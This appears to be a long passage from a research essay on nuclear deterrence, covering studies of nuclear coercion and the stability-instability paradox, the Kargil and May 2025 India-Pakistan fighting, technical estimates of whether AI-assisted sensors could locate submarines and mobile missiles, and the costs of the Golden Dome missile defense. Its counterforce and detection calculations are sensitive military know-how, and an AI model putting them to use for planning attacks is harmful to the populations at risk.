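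A second dispute is over whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. In a 2013 study of crises between nuclear-armed states, Matthew Kroenig counted each side of each crisis separately, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its goals 54 percent of the time, and the side with fewer 15 percent of the time. In the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behavior. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats from other states.

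The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands to change the status quo, including demands on non-nuclear states, while Kroenig also counted a state as successful if it defended what it had. Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear threats rarely extract concessions fits Jervis's theory, but Kroenig's result does not, because the theory predicts that the number of weapons should matter little.

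Long and Green object that both studies use poor measures of nuclear strength, because warhead counts do not show whether a state can find and destroy the other's weapons. The Soviet stockpile, for example, was the largest in the world when it peaked at 40,723 warheads in 1986. Yet in the same decade, the defense ministry's adviser expected Soviet land-based missiles to hit only 80 targets in retaliation.

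The most direct test of the stability-instability paradox is Kroenig and Trager's 2015 working paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. Its data cover every pair of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, a total of 624 pair-years and 46 militarized disputes, which range from threats to war. Kroenig and Trager counted a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 percent of years and unstable pairs in 4 percent. After controlling for distance, trade, democracy and conventional strength, they estimated that stability raises the chance of a dispute by 952 percent.

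That percentage makes the increase sound larger than it is. The estimated chance in a typical year rose from 0.05 percent to 0.5 percent, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap. The measure is also weak, because a state that can reach its rival's homeland may not be able to do so after a first strike. Kroenig and Trager tried a stricter version that required neither state to own 75 percent or more of the pair's warheads, and the relationship held. It also held when they left out the main nuclear rivals. They interpret this as support for the paradox, which is reasonable if "conflict" means mostly threats and shows of force. The paper offers much less evidence about conventional war.

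All of these studies have few cases to work with, because few pairs of states have ever both had nuclear weapons, and the years of one rivalry are not independent tests. They also face a selection problem. Governments may build secure forces because they expect trouble with a particular rival, which would make secure forces look like a cause of disputes. Kroenig and Trager tried to allow for this by predicting stability from each state's general power. Adding that prediction to the analysis reduced the estimated effect to roughly 400 percent, but general power is a crude guide to whom a government expects to fight. Selection also affects studies of threats. If a nuclear state's rivals give way before it makes a demand, those successes never enter the data, which leaves only the hard cases.

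The main limitation of this evidence is that nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so nobody can measure how secure forces affect the chance of one. Suppose that each pair of states without mutual reach had a one-in-300 chance of nuclear war each year, which would be extremely dangerous. Kroenig and Trager's data include 318 such pair-years. If these were independent, the chance of no nuclear war in any of them would still be about 35 percent. The record is therefore compatible with secure forces having greatly reduced the danger or having made no difference.

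### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan are the main test of the paradox outside the Cold War. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In the spring of 1999, Indian forces discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied heights near Kargil, on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook most of them in fighting that killed roughly a thousand soldiers, and Pakistan withdrew the rest under American pressure.

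The timing suggests that Pakistan felt safer starting a small war because its bomb would deter a large one. Sumit Ganguly and Paul Kapur, two specialists on South Asia, have debated whether the nuclear tests encouraged such conflicts or the conflicts happened despite them. India and Pakistan had already gone to war in 1947, 1965 and 1971, so another war over Kashmir does not need a nuclear explanation.

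Kargil also fits the paradox poorly, because the paradox concerns rivals with secure retaliatory forces, and a year after the tests neither country had a large or well-protected arsenal. Kapur has argued that Pakistan instead gained freedom to act from a real danger that fighting would escalate, which restrained India and drew in outside powers. India's conduct fits Kapur's argument better than a belief that nuclear war was impossible. It used its air force but ordered it not to cross the Line of Control, although crossing would have made it easier to cut off the Pakistani positions.

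By 2025 both countries had larger and more varied arsenals. In April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Indian strikes began on May 7, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the fighting a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers and describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Those strikes crossed a boundary that India had respected in 1999.

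The fighting fits the paradox if the larger arsenals made each side more confident that the other would not use nuclear weapons. But India had also acquired accurate long-range missiles and drones, which let it strike far into Pakistan without sending in troops, and its government had promised voters that it would punish attacks it blamed on Pakistan. One pair of countries is not enough evidence to separate these causes. Fear of escalation also remained, since India described its first strikes as limited and avoided a ground invasion.

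Jervis predicted that crises between nuclear powers would be rare. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 counts against that prediction if both countries had the secure forces his theory requires, which is doubtful for 1999 and uncertain for 2025. The evidence better supports his expectation that the status quo would be easy to maintain. Pakistan has gained no territory in Kashmir since it acquired nuclear weapons, and neither round of fighting moved the Line of Control.

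## Technical studies of whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

During the Cold War, outside experts badly underestimated how well the United States could find Soviet submarines. Technical studies since 2006 have examined whether better sensors, and now AI, could expose other countries' nuclear forces in the same way or more completely. The evidence that forces have become easier to destroy is strong for silos and fairly good for mobile missiles in a small country. It is much weaker for mobile missiles in Russia or China, and weakest for quiet submarines in the open ocean.

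### Hardening, hiding and accuracy

A state can harden its nuclear weapons, as it does with silos, or hide them, as it does with submarines and missile trucks. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power for destroying hardened weapons. The distance at which an explosion exerts a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a warhead that lands ten times closer can be a thousand times weaker and still destroy the same silo. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) used this rule to estimate the effect of new navigation sensors that cut a missile's typical error from about 100 meters to a few. An attack on American silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people with 0.3-kiloton warheads, compared with one to seven million, mostly through fallout, with today's warheads. They add that bomber bases and command posts would still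 require large warheads, so an attack on the whole American force would still kill several million.

Submarines and mobile missiles are safe only while an attacker cannot find and track them. AI matters mostly for this task, because it can search far more sensor data than human analysts can.

### What Lieber and Press calculated

Lieber and Press have made the best-known case that both kinds of protection are eroding. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modeled a nuclear first strike and concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm both Russia and China. The modeled strike destroyed the entire Russian arsenal even though the model assumed that American weapons would be much less accurate and reliable than expected (Mother Jones, 2006). In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press explained that they chose Russia because it was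 the hardest case for their claim, and that analysts had used the same kind of model during the Cold War to show that neither side could win.

The 2006 result depended heavily on surprise. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes the scenario as a bolt-out-of-the-blue attack on forces that were not on alert. Submarines in port and missile trucks in their garages are fixed targets, so the same arsenal could be almost entirely vulnerable on an ordinary day and much safer a week into a crisis. Von Hippel notes that Lieber and Press wrote more cautiously a decade later, describing a trend toward vulnerability, and suggests this may be because Russia had begun keeping more of its missile submarines at sea and more of its mobile missiles in the field.

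That later work began with *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017). The clearest numbers in this work concern silos. Their 2018 summary, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, estimated the chance that one American warhead would destroy a hardened silo in 1985 and at the time of writing. The Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief on the same research, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, has a higher current figure for submarine warheads. The last column below shows how many of 200 silos would survive if the attacker aimed two warheads at each silo and the warheads succeeded or failed independently.

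| Warhead | Chance of destroying a silo | Silos left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | about 166 |
| Best land-based missile, 1985 | 54% | 42 |
| Land-based missile, 2018 summary | 75% | about 13 |
| Submarine missile, 2018 summary | 80% | 8 |
| Submarine missile, 2017 brief | 90% | 2 |

Lieber and Press published the figure of 42, and the other figures follow from the same arithmetic. They also wrote that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy every silo. Two independent warheads per silo, each with a 75 or 80 percent chance of destroying it, would leave about ten silos intact, so that result seems to rely on other improvements they describe. One is that American crews can now assign a failed missile's target to a spare within minutes, which matters because most remaining failures come from missiles that malfunction. Another is a fuse that changes the height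 of the explosion when a warhead is about to fall short or long.

Accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. An explosion near the ground raises a dust cloud that can destroy any warhead arriving soon afterwards, a problem known as fratricide. When many warheads missed, the dust from a miss could protect the silo from the next warhead. Now that few miss, the explosion that raises the dust has usually destroyed the silo.

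Lieber and Press acknowledge that they do not know whether American war plans make full use of retargeting, and that their model omits the skill of the attacking crews, errors in intelligence and the possibility that the victim launches on warning. Launch on warning is probably the most important omission, because the attacker gains nothing by destroying an empty silo. Leitenberg (2026) lists similar constraints, including unreliable missiles and systematic errors in aim.

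The physicists Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the technical point about silos but doubted its importance. They wrote in a 2018 letter that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and that planners had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. China has since built hundreds of silos, which weakens the first part of this objection. Lieber and Press replied that many states also keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and control them from hardened command posts. That is true, but it applies only to weapons that have not left their bases. Once a crisis has begun, a state's ability to retaliate depends mainly on whether the other side can find its submarines and mobile missiles.

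### Finding mobile missiles

Ordinary satellite photography is of limited use for finding submarines and mobile missiles because it needs daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide over land about 30 percent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four had suitable conditions at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

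Radar works at night and through clouds. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects as it moves to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency their motion causes, but cannot detect parked ones. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build and about as much again to operate for 20 years, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional satellite costing roughly $1 billion.

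The price of a single radar satellite has fallen by a factor of 100 or more, but the cost of watching a given area may have fallen by a factor of only three or so, even after allowing for inflation. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that these cover ground about 100 times more slowly than the ones in the 2007 study, so matching 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44 billion to $88 billion before launch.

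The optimistic view is that AI will reduce this cost much further. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the price of 8,800 small satellites to between $4 billion and $9 billion, which any major power could afford. Pimpale also notes that the United States already plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Mass production may achieve some of the cost reduction without AI. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communication satellites in orbit by April 2024, and each cost about $250,000 to build, though a radar satellite needs more power and a more complicated payload.

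Lieber and Press used commercial mapping software to estimate how well current sensors could watch North Korea. They found that existing satellites could image the roads around its missile bases at least every 90 minutes and that drones could watch the whole road network indefinitely. The drones matter much more than the satellites, because a truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour can travel 75 kilometers in 90 minutes. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that this result does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Besides being larger, these countries are harder to watch because surveillance aircraft cannot fly over them in peacetime and would face strong air defenses in a war.

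A constellation watching a large country would also produce far more images than analysts could look at, so software would have to pick out the launchers. Because launchers are rare, even a very accurate program can produce more false targets than real ones. Fetter and Sankaran note that a program that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which would happen if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher. In a country with 100 launchers and 10 million other vehicles, the same program would flag about 1,000 ordinary vehicles, or ten for each launcher.

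This problem could shrink quickly. If the error rate fell by a factor of 100, the program would flag only about ten ordinary vehicles in the whole country. An attacker with continuous coverage could also follow each launcher from its base, which would be easier than picking it out of traffic later.

Software can fail in less predictable ways, however. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It did well until testers gave it data from a sensor tracking several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was then right about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Changes too small for a person to notice can also make a neural network misclassify an image. The same changes often work on other networks, and an attacker can design them without access to the target program's inner workings.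 In 2020 one team defeated 13 proposed defenses against such changes.

Fetter and Sankaran relied here on evidence from 2021 and earlier, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They also cited a 2020 study's forecast that further progress in deep learning would be economically unsustainable, which has not held up. A more lasting difficulty is that software has to learn from what launchers look like in peacetime. A state that expects an attack can keep its best disguises out of its exercises, so the attacker would first see them during the attack, when it would have to be right about every target.

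An attacker that finds a launcher still has to hit it. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In 30 minutes, a truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometers, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometers if it can leave the road. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that covering everywhere the truck might have gone would take several to a dozen warheads if it had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could choose among roads or drive across country. Attacking 100 launchers with that freedom of movement would take thousands of warheads.

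Shorter flights would give mobile launchers less time to move. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, while a truck carrying a missile could drive only about eight kilometers in that time. But such a short flight may not reach launchers deep inside Russia or China. The attacker could instead send updated positions to missiles already in the air. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such messages, because it fears that an enemy could interfere with them or even divert a warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver after they separate, about ten minutes after launch. Using better tracking would therefore require either a very large attack or a new generation of missiles.

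Mobile missiles are probably most vulnerable before they scatter. The US military has funded research on software that searches satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another country is preparing a launch. AI seems better suited to this than to following missile trucks, since bases do not move and preparations take time. Fetter and Sankaran think the ability to detect such preparations could persuade a government that it has a brief opportunity to attack. A state that knew its bases were under constant watch might hesitate to scatter its missiles, since doing so can look like preparation for war.

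### Finding submarines

Navies have found submarines mainly by listening for the noise of their machinery and propellers. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) argue that any serious estimate of the danger to American missile submarines has to start with how far away another navy could hear one, which Lieber and Press did not calculate. The submarines' noise level is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class.

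If sound spreads evenly in all directions, it loses 20 decibels every time the distance grows tenfold. A 110-decibel submarine would then be audible ten times as far away as a 90-decibel one, and over 100 times the area. Under the same assumption, AI software that could recognize a submarine from a signal ten times weaker, a gain of ten decibels, would roughly triple the range of each listening device and cut the number of devices needed to cover an area to a tenth. A submarine builder could cancel this gain by making the boat ten decibels quieter.

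In *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Miasnikov stresses that detection distances in any one region vary greatly with background noise and how well sound travels. He used wind speed records to estimate how often a given detection range is possible. Software that predicts these conditions would help hunters decide when and where to listen, but it would also help submarine commanders decide where to hide.

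Lieber and Press based their case on the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press assumed further advances in listening and data processing would help hunters as much as past ones did, although physics limits what such advances can achieve. Ludvik makes the narrower criticism that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to use Cold War data, which can show how vulnerable submarines once were and could be again, but not how vulnerable they are now. Lieber and Press have replied that new American submarines must evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years, and that Russian and Chinese submarines have a harder task because the United States leads in undersea warfare.

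The two sides are partly discussing different navies, since Snyder and Pelopidas discuss the American fleet, while the historical record is of American forces hunting Soviet submarines. Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose submarines they are, who is hunting them and where.

Geography matters most for sensors on the seabed. Modern arrays can include thousands of upward-facing listening devices in deep water, each covering a zone about 20 miles (32 kilometers) wide at the surface. A row of ten could span a strait 300 kilometers wide, but covering the whole area in which American missile submarines can operate would take more than 350,000. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) identifies chokepoints, including the gap between Greenland,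 Iceland and Britain, where sensors and AI could warn of passing missile submarines. He also expects AI to help navies plan searches, react faster and keep track of what they find. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean tried to build ocean datasets and use them to train software to track better than people can.

A line of sensors detects only submarines that cross it. A country with long-range missiles can keep its submarines behind the line, as the Soviet Union did with the Delta class.

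Pimpale relies instead on looking for submarines from space. He cites research showing that radar can, under certain conditions, detect the wake a moving submarine leaves in the water above it. Fetter and Sankaran agree that this is possible for a shallow, fast submarine, which raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimeters. But a radar could detect these waves only in its sharpest mode, which covers a small area, so the searcher would already have to know roughly where the submarine was. When a radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable surface waves. Missile submarines on patrol have good reason to travel slowly and deep, so more satellites and better software would help little in finding them.

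Pimpale also proposes satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea and measure the reflections. He writes that certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, even when they are not moving and leave no wake. But water absorbs and scatters light. If clear ocean water removes 3 percent of the light in every meter, only about five millionths of a pulse would survive the trip to a depth of 200 meters and back, even if the submarine reflected all of it straight upward. At 100 meters, about 440 times as much would return. A submarine could therefore make itself much harder to detect by going deeper, and murky water or clouds would protect it at any depth. The method may work in some places on some days, but a first strike would require it to work against every submarine on the same day.

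A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. This distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor that is 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional sensors can detect a well-protected missile submarine at a few hundred meters. Quantum sensors, which exploit the sensitivity of single particles or tiny circuits, might do so at a few kilometers, or ten kilometers at the theoretical limit. Natural variations in the Earth's field are many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest change these sensors can measure. AI could help separate a submarine's signal from this background, but nobody has shown that a sensor can do so reliably at sea. Gravity sensors would be very hard to deceive, but their range is a few hundred meters at best.

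At such short ranges, searching the ocean would take an enormous number of sensors. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers and remain within range of targets in Russia. Covering this area continuously with sensors that reach five kilometers would take nearly four million floating platforms. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even scanning it once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones, operating all the time.

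The same scan would take far fewer drones against a country whose submarines stay close to home. If they had to remain within three million square kilometers, a little less than the area of the South China Sea, it would take about 100 drone aircraft or 1,000 underwater drones. This is the strongest reason to think that AI and cheap drones could threaten some countries' submarines long before they threaten America's. However, the defender's air force and navy would try to stop drones from operating there.

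A daily scan would not be enough for an attack in either case. At 5 knots, a submarine can travel about 220 kilometers in a day, so day-old information leaves an area of roughly 150,000 square kilometers to search. The hunter has to follow the submarine after finding it. Pimpale thinks only underwater drones can do this consistently, and that the main obstacle is making them operate on their own, which AI could solve.

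Fetter and Sankaran see energy as the harder problem. They write that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The power needed to move a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone following a submarine needs about 27 times as much power at 15 knots as at 5. Several battery-powered drones could take turns, but this would add to the cost and create more chances to lose the submarine. DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in-water tests of a prototype of its long-range Manta Ray drone in 2024, but such vehicles have not yet been proven in operations.

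In the ten-submarine calculation, the danger was much greater when one discovery could expose every boat at once. Drones following separate submarines can lose them separately, but a satellite sensor able to detect any slow, deep submarine might expose the whole fleet. The claims about detecting submarines by their wakes or with lasers therefore deserve close attention, even though the evidence for them is weak.

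### Whether AI also helps the hider

Carr and MacDonald mainly objected that Lieber and Press listed improvements for seekers without comparing them with what hiders could do in response. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures could work, especially for rich countries, but still thought hiding had become harder. Mobile missile crews once had little to fear deep inside their own country, but now have to time their movements around radar satellites and worry about hidden ground sensors.

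The cheapest way to hide a missile truck may be to make it look like any other truck. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked identical to a common semi-trailer truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet highways. Crews can also use radar-absorbing materials and jammers, and communicate by landline. Unlike a truck carrying a realistic decoy missile, a disguised launcher does not add to the number of suspicious-looking vehicles, so it directly undermines the identification step, where AI is supposed to help.

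AI could improve some of these methods. Satellites can locate a launcher by its radio signals, but Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could now use generative AI to produce many false transmissions that would be hard to distinguish from real ones, and could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. They also think quantum sensors will probably provide very precise navigation without satellites within 10 to 20 years, much sooner than they expect such sensors to help find submarines over a wide area. A submarine with such a system would need fewer position updates from satellites, so it would need to come near the surface less often.

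Submarines can also release magnetic decoys. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be feasible to give each submarine hundreds or thousands of cheap ones. The decoys could imitate the submarine or produce much stronger fields that hide it. They seem more useful against a drone that is already following the submarine than against a wide search, since releasing them could reveal that a submarine is nearby.

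The US Navy has also spent decades trying to find its own boats. Soon after the first missile submarines went to sea in the early 1960s, the office that built their weapons asked whether the Soviets could detect them. Holmboe writes that the program that followed at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory helped the Navy develop tactics and countermeasures. According to Defense Daily's *Navy Striving To Reduce Detectability Of Next Boomers*, the Navy tried to anticipate the threats of the next half century when it designed the Ohio class's replacement.

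A country that hides submarines and mobile missiles has an important advantage because it can test new sensors and software against its own forces, whereas an attacker can test against them only when they happen to come within reach. AI makes these tests more valuable, since the hider can use the same recognition software as a seeker to learn which features give its forces away. But the hider cannot be sure that its tests match what the enemy has, and a new submarine class has to last for decades while software can change in weeks.

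*Transparent Oceans?*, a report by scientists and defense experts, concludes that future technologies will make the oceans broadly transparent and that counter-detection will matter less than it has in the past. However, the physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote in 2018, in reply to Lieber and Press, that he knew of nothing in the laws of physics that would prevent surviving submarines from retaliating. Both positions seem too strong. The report's conclusion conflicts with the known limits on wakes, light and magnetism in the open ocean, and the Soviet experience shows that submarines are not safe just because they are underwater.

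### Physics, cost and the pace of AI

Better AI would not change whether a slow, deep submarine leaves a trace in seawater that a satellite could measure. AI could still help researchers find a new way to detect submarines. An analysis of existing sensors cannot rule out the invention of a new one, so states have reason to keep more than one kind of launcher, even if submarines seem safe now.

Pimpale and the skeptics disagree about mobile missiles mainly over cost and what lower costs would change. Pimpale writes that the obstacles to a successful first strike have been expensive to overcome but not physically impossible. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. If AI made such a constellation cheap, the remaining obstacles would be disguise and missile flight time, which depend little on the price of satellites.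 For submarines, at $1 million per underwater drone, a fleet able to scan America's patrol area daily would cost $100 billion. A tenfold cut would bring this to $10 billion, but that figure assumes a five-kilometer sensor that does not yet work at sea, and the fleet would have no means of following what it found.

The pace of AI progress matters most for recognizing launchers, combining different kinds of data and letting drones operate autonomously. The older skeptical evidence is least reliable here, and Pimpale is right that an estimate based on today's software could soon be out of date. His own forecast requires AI to become as useful in aerospace engineering as it is in programming, and a government to then build and deploy several very large systems before its rival responds.

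Horowitz's doubts are more about how governments will behave than about sensors. He argues that many accounts of AI causing nuclear danger assume that militaries will act against their own interests, although militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work. He also expects people to overestimate a new technology at first and perhaps to trust it too little later. A government that overestimates its own tracking software might consider an attack that would fail, while one that overestimates its rival's might scatter its missiles or adopt launch on warning in response to a threat that does not exist.

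Von Hippel takes an example from the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg of how a government can react to learning that it is vulnerable. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Kennedy administration let Moscow know that new satellites had shown the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles. Von Hippel believes this drove the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles secretly to Cuba.

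## Technical studies of missile defense, command networks and the cost of staying survivable

The argument for MAD assumes that a state can afford to keep its retaliatory force safe because protecting the force costs less than threatening it. This assumption has never held for every weapon. Wohlstetter estimated that an attacker could offset new bomber bases for about ten cents or less per dollar spent on them. The assumption fits long-range missiles facing missile defenses much better, and Pimpale uses that case to explain why MAD has lasted and how AI might end it.

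Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of ten to one. If one side spends $100 million on 100 more missiles, the other must spend $1 billion to stay as well protected as before. But if interceptors cost $100,000 each, the other side needs only $10 million, and building more missiles becomes the losing strategy. Pimpale chose these prices as an illustration, and real missiles and interceptors cost far more.

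### What a disarming strike requires

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker has to do at the same time:

1. Keep the other side from launching on warning, either by using weapons that arrive very quickly or by disrupting its warning system.
2. Find the missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, which takes almost a direct hit on each.
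5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

An attacker that does well in one part of a first strike can do worse in another. For example, a strong missile defense can make up for a few silos that the strike missed. Surprise also helps, because most weapons are at known bases in peacetime. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker that struck without warning would only have to find a few submarines and hit everything else before the other side could fire. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a launch, and missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive sooner.

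Pimpale expects AI to help most with submarines, missile defense and the nuclear taboo. On the taboo, he argues that a strike with accurate, low-yield warheads, like the one Fetter and Sankaran estimated, would kill no more people than some wars that countries are willing to start. That would remove one reason for restraint, but a leader would still have to put the country's own cities at risk.

In this account, AI would by the mid-2030s do most of the design, systems integration and production engineering that make military hardware expensive. The leading country's costs would fall about tenfold while its rival's stayed the same, so the cost-exchange ratio would turn against the retaliator. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this.

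### Whether costs could fall tenfold

Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from the financial reports of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overhead such as contracts and compliance takes another 21 to 22 percent. Both are mostly office work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for building and launching the products.

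If AI did all the research and overhead for free, total costs would therefore fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall to between a third and a fifth of their current level. Pimpale replies that the price of parts includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. AI could make parts cheaper by reducing these expenses, but much of the saving would come from making more units, which a rich country can do without better AI. Research is also a smaller share of the cost when a factory builds the same satellite thousands of times.

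Testing limits how quickly any of this could happen. Pimpale acknowledges that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. If a ten-year program includes three years of flight tests that nobody can shorten, perfect AI could make it at most about 3.3 times faster. Better simulations could replace some tests, but a country planning a first strike would have more reason than most to insist on real ones.

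The most doubtful assumption is that the rival's costs would stay the same. A country that is behind in AI could still use it to cut costs. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If AI cut military costs tenfold at a steady rate over nine years, a country seven months behind would pay about 16 percent more than the leader, and one three years behind would pay a little over twice as much. Pimpale's original ratio of ten to one against the interceptor would still be nearly nine to one with a seven-month lead and almost five to one with a three-year lead. Reversing it would take a lead of more than nine years at that pace, or a sudden jump that the rival could not copy. Pimpale agrees that a small lead would give a small advantage, but he expects leads to grow because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and better AI will help to build its successor. His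 argument applies more plausibly to Russia than to China, since he expects Russia to depend on open models several years behind the best ones.

### Golden Dome and the price of stopping a missile

The United States now protects its territory from long-range missiles with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the shots are independent, firing four at each warhead raises this to about 96 percent. The system could then engage 11 warheads, with more than a one-in-three chance of missing at least one. Even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm the system, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*.

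Golden Dome is a program to build a much larger missile defense. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for defenses against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) summarizes a more modest plan that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, described in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect systems it mostly already has, to defend against a rogue state or a "decapitation" attack aimed at the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and new sensors. Protecting the people who would order retaliation is close to what Jervis counted as purely defensive, since it makes a first strike against the United States less attractive without making an American one easier. But interceptors that protect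 the whole country could also stop retaliation weakened by an American first strike.

Guetlein estimates that the program will cost $185 billion through 2035. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system that met the executive order's requirements would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon had not published its design, so CBO had to devise one, and Guetlein says CBO is not estimating what he is building.

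Space-based interceptors account for most of the gap, and the Pentagon has not committed to them. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* quotes Guetlein telling lawmakers that if they are not affordable, "we will not go into production." In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with twelve companies to develop prototypes, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by the start of December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the work on control software, and two more from the work on launching interceptors from spacecraft, after poor results in the first stage. Funding is uncertain too. The president asked for another $18 billion for fiscal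 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to come. In November the program was still running on money from the previous year's budget bill, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

In CBO's design, orbital interceptors are expensive because they have to hit a missile in the three to five minutes while its engines are burning, so they must be in low orbits, a few hundred kilometers up. Satellites that low circle the Earth constantly, and at any moment almost all of them are too far away to help. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's calculation that engaging ten missiles fired at about the same time would take 7,800 satellites, at an average of $22 million each. That is 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, for each missile. Air resistance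 also brings the satellites down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000. Over that period, the cost is about $74 billion per missile.

A retaliator could easily outbuild such a shield if it could fire all of its missiles. The interceptors are far more valuable after a first strike, because the retaliator must buy many missiles to have one more that survives. Suppose a new missile and its silo cost $100 million. Each extra survivor then costs $200 million if half of the missiles survive an attack, and $2 billion if one in 20 survives. The table compares these costs with what the other side would pay for enough satellites to stop one more missile, first at CBO's price and then at a tenth of that price, with the retaliator's costs unchanged.

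| Share of missiles that survive the first strike | Cost-exchange ratio at CBO's price | Cost-exchange ratio after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 170 to 1 | about 17 to 1 |
| 50% | about 86 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |
| 10% | about 17 to 1 | about 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% | about 9 to 1 | about 0.9 to 1 |
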